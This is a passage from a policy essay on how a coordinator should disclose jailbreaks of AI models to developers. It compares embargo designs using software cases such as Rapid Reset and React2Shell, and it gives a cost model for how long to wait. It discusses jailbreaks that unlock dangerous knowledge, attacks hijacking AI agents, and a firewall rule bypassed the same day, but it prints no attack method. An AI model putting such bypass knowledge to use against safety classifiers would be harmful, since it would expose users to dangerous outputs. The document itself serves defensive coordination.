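| Design | Who has protection when the method comes out | Who is left out | What ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone at once | Users of every developer that finished in time | People relying on old copies of open-weight models | The agreed date, or a leak by any of the 40 |
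| Tell a small circle of closed developers | Users of the largest services | Smaller developers, most open-weight developers and their users | The circle is ready, or an outsider notices its repairs |
| Tell groups in sequence | Users of the largest services and some others | The last group, which gets little time | The agreed date, or a leak, which becomes likelier as each group joins |
| Announce the finding, hold back the method | People who can act on a warning alone | Developers that need the method and have not received it privately | Somebody works out the method |
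| Publish everything immediately | People who can protect themselves the same day | Everyone who has to wait for a developer | There is no secret to end |

### Telling everyone at once

CERT/CC handled a software case of this kind in 2025. Many companies and volunteer projects have written their own versions of HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages. Researchers at Tel Aviv University found an attack, MadeYouReset, that makes a server cancel requests it has already started processing. The attacker can then keep sending more until the server is overloaded. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* describes how CERT/CC coordinated the response before any real attack appeared.

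Varnish Software, one of the affected vendors, joined the case on 28 May and released a fix for its commercial product on 19 June. It then kept the flaw secret for another 55 days, until public disclosure on 13 August (Varnish Software, 2025).

An AI coordinator would first need to know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI*, the reporting tool, can already send one report to dozens of developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres whose members subscribe to tags, so that Meta would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3". Finders would then not have to guess who is responsible. But Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and that small organisations would find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to it.

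Telling 40 developers about a jailbreak also means trusting all 40 to keep it secret, and one careless developer can end the embargo for everyone. But if the jailbreak gives access to dangerous knowledge, the only developers a coordinator can safely leave out are those whose models are too weak to provide it.

### Starting with a few large operators

In two recent software cases, the first defences went into the networks of a few companies that carry or host other people's websites.

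The first was Rapid Reset, an earlier attack on HTTP/2 in which the attacker repeatedly sends requests and immediately cancels them. Attackers were already using it when the large operators discovered it in late August 2023. One attack on Google peaked at 398 million requests a second and produced more requests in two minutes than Wikipedia had article views in all of September, according to Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*. Google shared what it learned with other cloud companies and the maintainers of web server software while the attacks continued.

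The companies went public on 10 October, about six weeks after the attacks began. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks* (2023) explains that the company had restricted the information so that as many security vendors as possible could react. By the time of the announcement, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon had defences for their own customers, but people who ran their own servers were worse off. Shread (2023), in *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers*, reported the companies' warning that every modern web server was still vulnerable. The main public mailing list for open-source security had no message about the attack until Coopersmith (2023) noticed the news coverage and posted *CVE-2023-44487*, which listed 15 open-source programs to check.

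The disclosure of React2Shell, in December 2025, was much faster. React is a free library for building websites, and the flaw let anyone run code without a password on a server that used certain parts of it. Lachlan Davidson reported it on 29 November. According to the notice from React (2025), the team had a fix on 1 December and began working with hosting companies to block attacks, then published the fix on 3 December.

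Talha Tariq of Vercel, which maintains a popular framework built on React, organised much of this by personally contacting security chiefs at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. He told CyberScoop that the industry needed a more sustainable method (*Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*).

Cloudflare switched on a firewall rule the day before the React flaw was made public. The rule's description was vague and did not mention React, and Cloudflare renamed the rule after the flaw was public (Cloudflare, *WAF Release*, 2025). An AI developer could deploy a new safety classifier the same way.

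These early defences helped but did not last. Sylvie, who found the flaw with Davidson, recalls on sylvie.fyi that Cloudflare's rule blocked their exploit at first, but that they found a way round it the same day and told Cloudflare. Vercel then offered $50,000 for each new way past its own firewall and paid $1 million for 20 of them. By mid-December attackers had hit more than 60 organisations.

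Relying on a few operators also means that one operator's mistake affects many people. On 5 December, while Cloudflare was improving its defence against React2Shell, a related change broke part of its network for 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it carries, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Temporary firewall rules were still a reasonable approach, because they only have to work until site owners install the real fix, and otherwise every site would have started without them. AWS (2025) also updated its firewall rules, but still told customers running their own copies of React to install the fix immediately.

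The AI counterpart would be a group of perhaps a dozen developers of closed models, which together serve most users. This would work for an attack that hijacks AI agents, because each developer's fix protects its own customers, much as Cloudflare's did. It would work for a jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge only if the group included nearly every developer with a capable enough model.

### Telling groups in sequence

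A coordinator can tell the closed developers first, then the companies that host open-weight models, then everyone else. The later groups have less time to leak the secret but still learn it before publication.

Notifying groups in sequence can fail because the first group's fix may reveal the flaw before the last group hears of it. This happened in 2026 with another HTTP/2 attack, which the security company Calif found using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and described in *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*. The attack let a home computer make a vulnerable server unreachable within seconds. Calif told the makers of the nginx web server in April, and they released a defence the next day. Calif then "more or less forgot about it", as it admitted in the comments, until it cleaned up a backlog. It told the Apache developers on 27 May, and they wrote a fix that day.

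Calif gave the two public fixes to an AI model, which used them to find the same weakness in Microsoft's web server, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora. Anyone else could have done the same, so those three vendors were at risk from the moment the fixes appeared.

The remedy is for all the developers to agree not to release a visible fix until the last group has had its allotted time. Closed AI developers could keep to this agreement more easily than open-source projects, because they can change a classifier without publishing any code.

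Someone also has to decide the order, and developers will resent a list that their rivals drew up in the middle of a crisis. A coordinator could avoid some of that resentment by publishing the criteria beforehand, such as how many people use a model, how capable it is, and whether the developer can change it without users having to do anything.

### Announcing the finding and holding back the method

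In its notice, React listed the vulnerable versions and where to get the fix, and promised more details once the fix had been rolled out. According to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the first working public exploit appeared about 30 hours later. Sylvie suspected that Amazon's published firewall rules had sped up the exploit's development, because several people working alongside its author said the rules had given them a big clue.

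Outsiders would probably need longer to work out a jailbreak from a public notice than the thirty hours in the React case. React had to publish its fix, and anyone could study the change. A jailbreak notice can leave out code and name only the affected developers and the kind of harm, which gives outsiders little to work with. The details of the Kaminsky DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days after a notice that named the type of attack.

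Withholding the method also makes it easier for false information to spread. On the day React2Shell became public, someone posted a fake exploit that circulated widely. Some reputable sites reported it as real, and people built scanning tools on it that wrongly showed sites as safe. A coordinator could reduce this risk by offering developers a private test, so they do not have to rely on rumours.

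Another worry is that a finder could exaggerate, because nobody can check a claim without seeing the method. Sylvie and Davidson partly addressed this by posting a hash of their exploit before publication. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the file, but once the file is public, anyone can confirm that the two match. The hash proves that the finder had the exploit by the date it was posted, but outsiders would still need a coordinator that had tried the exploit to confirm that it works.

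### Publishing everything immediately

Calif published its HTTP/2 attack in full while three of the five vendors still had no fix. It reasoned that capable AI models could now turn the public fixes for nginx and Apache into a working attack, so withholding the details would mainly keep users from protecting themselves. Users of the other three servers could switch off HTTP/2 or put a stricter server in front of theirs.

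Critics on Calif's site, some of them defending Envoy, were angry. One said Calif had filed its report on 27 May and published on 2 June, and should have used CERT/CC's VINCE to reach every maker of HTTP/2 software. Another thought such short deadlines were appropriate only for attacks already in use or vendors known to behave badly. Calif replied that withholding details after the fixes are public does more harm than good. Envoy released its own fix by 3 June.

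Calif was probably right that the problem could not have stayed secret much longer, but that was partly because of how Calif had handled it. If Calif had tested all five servers in April and told the vendors together, nginx's fix would not have come out weeks before the other vendors heard about the problem.

The argument for immediate publication is weaker for most jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. A closed developer's fix reveals much less than a public change to source code, and few people can protect themselves from a jailbreak by switching something off. The argument is stronger if several finders have already reported the same technique or if attackers are using it.

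### A rule for how long to wait

Economists have studied similar choices for software. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reviews models in which a planner sets the publication date so as to hurry vendors without making them release poor fixes. A simpler rule is enough to compare the designs here. It needs five quantities:

- C, the harm that publication would do if nobody had any protection
- f, the share of exposure that gains protection on a given day
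- w, the daily cost of silence, meaning harm that a public warning would have prevented
- h, the chance that the secret gets out on a given day
- k, the extra harm if it gets out unplanned, before advice is ready

If a share F of exposure has protection already, publishing today does harm of C(1 − F). Publishing tomorrow does harm of C(1 − F − f), so one more day of waiting saves C·f. That day costs w for certain, and it costs k with probability h. Waiting another day is therefore worthwhile as long as

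C·f > w + h·k

This fits what happened with React2Shell. Between 1 and 3 December, hosting companies were adding defences for large numbers of sites, so f was high. After that, the owners of the remaining sites had to install the fix themselves, and they would not do so until somebody told them about it. React published when further secrecy would have protected hardly anyone.

The rule can end an embargo too early when protection arrives all at once. If a developer's classifier will be ready in ten days and does nothing before then, f is zero for nine days, and applying the rule one day at a time would end the embargo immediately. The organiser should instead compare the whole gain with the total harm from waiting ten days.

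An organiser also should not use the rule to grant repeated extensions. Research covered in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* found that disclosure makes vendors release fixes sooner, so f depends partly on the deadline. It is better to estimate f at the start, set a date and keep to it unless something important changes.

### Forty developers and twenty days

This example uses assumed numbers. C, the harm from publishing when nobody has protection, is set at 100, so one unit is 1% of that harm. Each day of silence adds 0.5 units, and an unplanned leak adds 20. With 40 developers informed, the leak and rediscovery rates used earlier for software give h = 0.021 (40 × 0.0005 + 0.001). Waiting one more day therefore adds an expected 0.5 + 0.021 × 20 = 0.92 units of harm.

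Suppose the closed developers can protect 80% of exposure, at an even pace, over 20 days, which is about as long as Anthropic needed for its classifier in June 2026. The open-weight developers protect only another 2% over the following 60 days, because they cannot repair copies people already have.

| Period | Exposure protected per day | Gain from one more day | Cost of one more day |
|---|---|---|---|
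| Days 1 to 20 | 4% | 4 | 0.92 |
| Days 21 to 80 | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The coordinator should publish on day 20. Waiting the extra 60 days would prevent 2 units of harm but cause up to 55, so moderate errors in the assumptions would not change this conclusion.

The secret has a 66% chance of lasting until day 20. If the coordinator tells only the 12 developers that supply the 80%, h falls to 0.007 and the chance rises to 87%. The expected harm also differs. If the secret holds, harm totals 30 units, with 20 from exposure that still has no protection and 10 from the 20 days of silence. A leak raises the total, especially if it comes early.

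| Who hears before the public | Chance of lasting 20 days | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Not applicable | 100 |
| All 40 from the start | 66% | 50 |
| 12 from the start, the other 28 from day 15 | 81% | 39 |
| 12 only | 87% | 37 |

Any of the three embargoes is much better than immediate publication. Telling the other 28 developers on the first day would be worthwhile only if they could protect about another 15% of exposure by day 20. Telling them five days before publication would be worthwhile if they could protect only about 2%, which some of them could probably do by adding a filter to their own online services.

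These differences depend heavily on the leak rate, which is a guess. CERT/CC's record suggests that the true rate could be far lower. If each developer were a tenth as likely to leak, the embargo would have a 94% chance of lasting 20 days with 40 developers and a 97% chance with 12, so there would be little reason to leave anyone out.

### When the attack is already in use

If attackers have the jailbreak before the embargo begins, C falls because some attackers learn nothing new from publication, and w rises because people who might have protected themselves are being harmed. Suppose C falls to 50 and w rises to 2. Another day of embargo then prevents 2 units of harm but adds 2.42, so the coordinator should publish immediately.

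But w includes only the harm a warning would prevent. If victims could do nothing with a warning, silence adds little harm, however many attacks there are. During Rapid Reset, owners of exposed websites could have turned off HTTP/2 or moved behind a large protective network. Cloudflare called turning off HTTP/2 a last resort because it makes websites slower. Still, for six weeks most owners didn't know they had a reason to consider either option.

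It is therefore hard to say whether the operators waited too long. The web server projects needed the method to write their fixes, but publishing it would have let many more attackers use it. An early warning that left out the method might have been a better compromise, since attackers who already had the method would have learned nothing from the warning.

A warning can be very useful to companies that use AI agents. A company that hears of an attack on its email assistant can disconnect the assistant from its mail until the developer fixes the flaw. A warning is less useful for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the potential victims have nothing to disconnect.

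### When open-weight developers can do more

The 2% in the worked case may be too low if companies that host open-weight models can add filters. Suppose hosts could protect another 10% of exposure over ten days, starting on day 20. If this required no new recipients, waiting would gain 1 unit and lose 0.92 each day, so waiting until day 30 would be marginally worthwhile. The chance that the secret lasted that long would fall to 53%.

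If the coordinator had to tell 20 hosts, though, h would rise to 0.031 and the daily loss to 1.12, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The coordinator would do better to tell the hosts on day 10, if the developers have a filter for them by then, and still publish on day 20. The hosts would add about 10 units of protection, while the extra leaks would take away about 4, including protection that an early leak would stop others from finishing.

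Open-weight developers would have to do far more to justify the long embargo they might ask for. Even if they could protect all of the remaining 20%, they would have to finish within about 22 days of the closed developers for the wait to be worthwhile.

### Developers left outside the circle

Telling only 12 developers gives the lowest expected harm in the worked case, but the calculation ignores who suffers that harm. If only those 12 are told, nearly all the remaining harm falls on people who use the other 28 developers' models, and neither they nor those developers had any say. Giving the 28 five days' notice raises expected harm by only about 2 units, which is less than the uncertainty in the numbers and a small increase to accept for the sake of fairness.

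Members of a circle can also turn early notice into a commercial advantage. On the day Rapid Reset became public, Cloudflare said its customers were already protected, and Google suggested that organisations could use its cloud instead of paying for their own defences. Both statements were useful to people under attack, and Cloudflare offered free help. They were also good advertisements, and smaller competitors without advance notice could not make the same offer.

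Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives some idea of how large such an advantage can be, though the comparison is loose because the project offered early access to an AI model and was not an embargo. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the 13 large American organisations that had access with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of those flaws that attackers exploited within a month was 1.4% before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points, also relative to the Chinese firms.

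Some of the gap may have other causes, because the Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules and Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. Mosk also counted flaws that became public rather than measuring how secure the software was.

Outsiders did get one unexpected benefit. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They apparently moved to products where they faced less competition from the AI model. An embargo circle would not help outsiders in this way, because they would not know there was anything to look for.

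A coordinator can limit the commercial advantage of early notice without telling everyone on the first day. It could ask members not to advertise their protection until outsiders have had a week or two to catch up. It could also publish the date each developer heard about the flaw, as CERT/CC did for its two shared jailbreaks in 2025. Glasswing added roughly 150 organisations in over 15 countries after eight weeks, which suggests that the group told first can grow later.

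### Attacks with no fix

If nobody can build a defence, f is zero, and under the rule the coordinator should publish at once. That would be a bad response to a jailbreak that gives access to dangerous knowledge. The rule only compares publishing today with publishing tomorrow, so it assumes the method will eventually be published. When there is no fix, the coordinator can also decide never to publish it.

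Suppose only the finder and the coordinator know, so h is 0.002, and better-defended models will replace the vulnerable ones in 180 days. There is about a 30% chance that the method gets out before then. With C at 100 and k at 20, the expected harm from that is about 36 units. Keeping quiet is better than publishing as long as silence does less than about 0.4 units of harm a day. At the 0.5 assumed earlier, publishing would be slightly better.

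A public warning that left out the method could reduce the harm from secrecy, since governments and companies could prepare and developers could delay releasing a new model. It would also make some people start looking for the method. In the 20-day case with 12 developers, a warning on the first day that made rediscovery ten times as likely would cut the chance of keeping the method secret from 87% to 73%. If the warning came five days before publication, the chance would be 83%.

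The estimate of 180 days is the weakest part of this argument for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use.

A jailbreak can belong in this category even if most developers can block it. The worked case assumed that protecting 80% of exposure prevents 80% of the harm, which is not true if one equally capable open-weight model remains vulnerable. The coordinator should then treat f as close to zero, however quickly those developers are working, and leave the method out of its public announcement of the finding.
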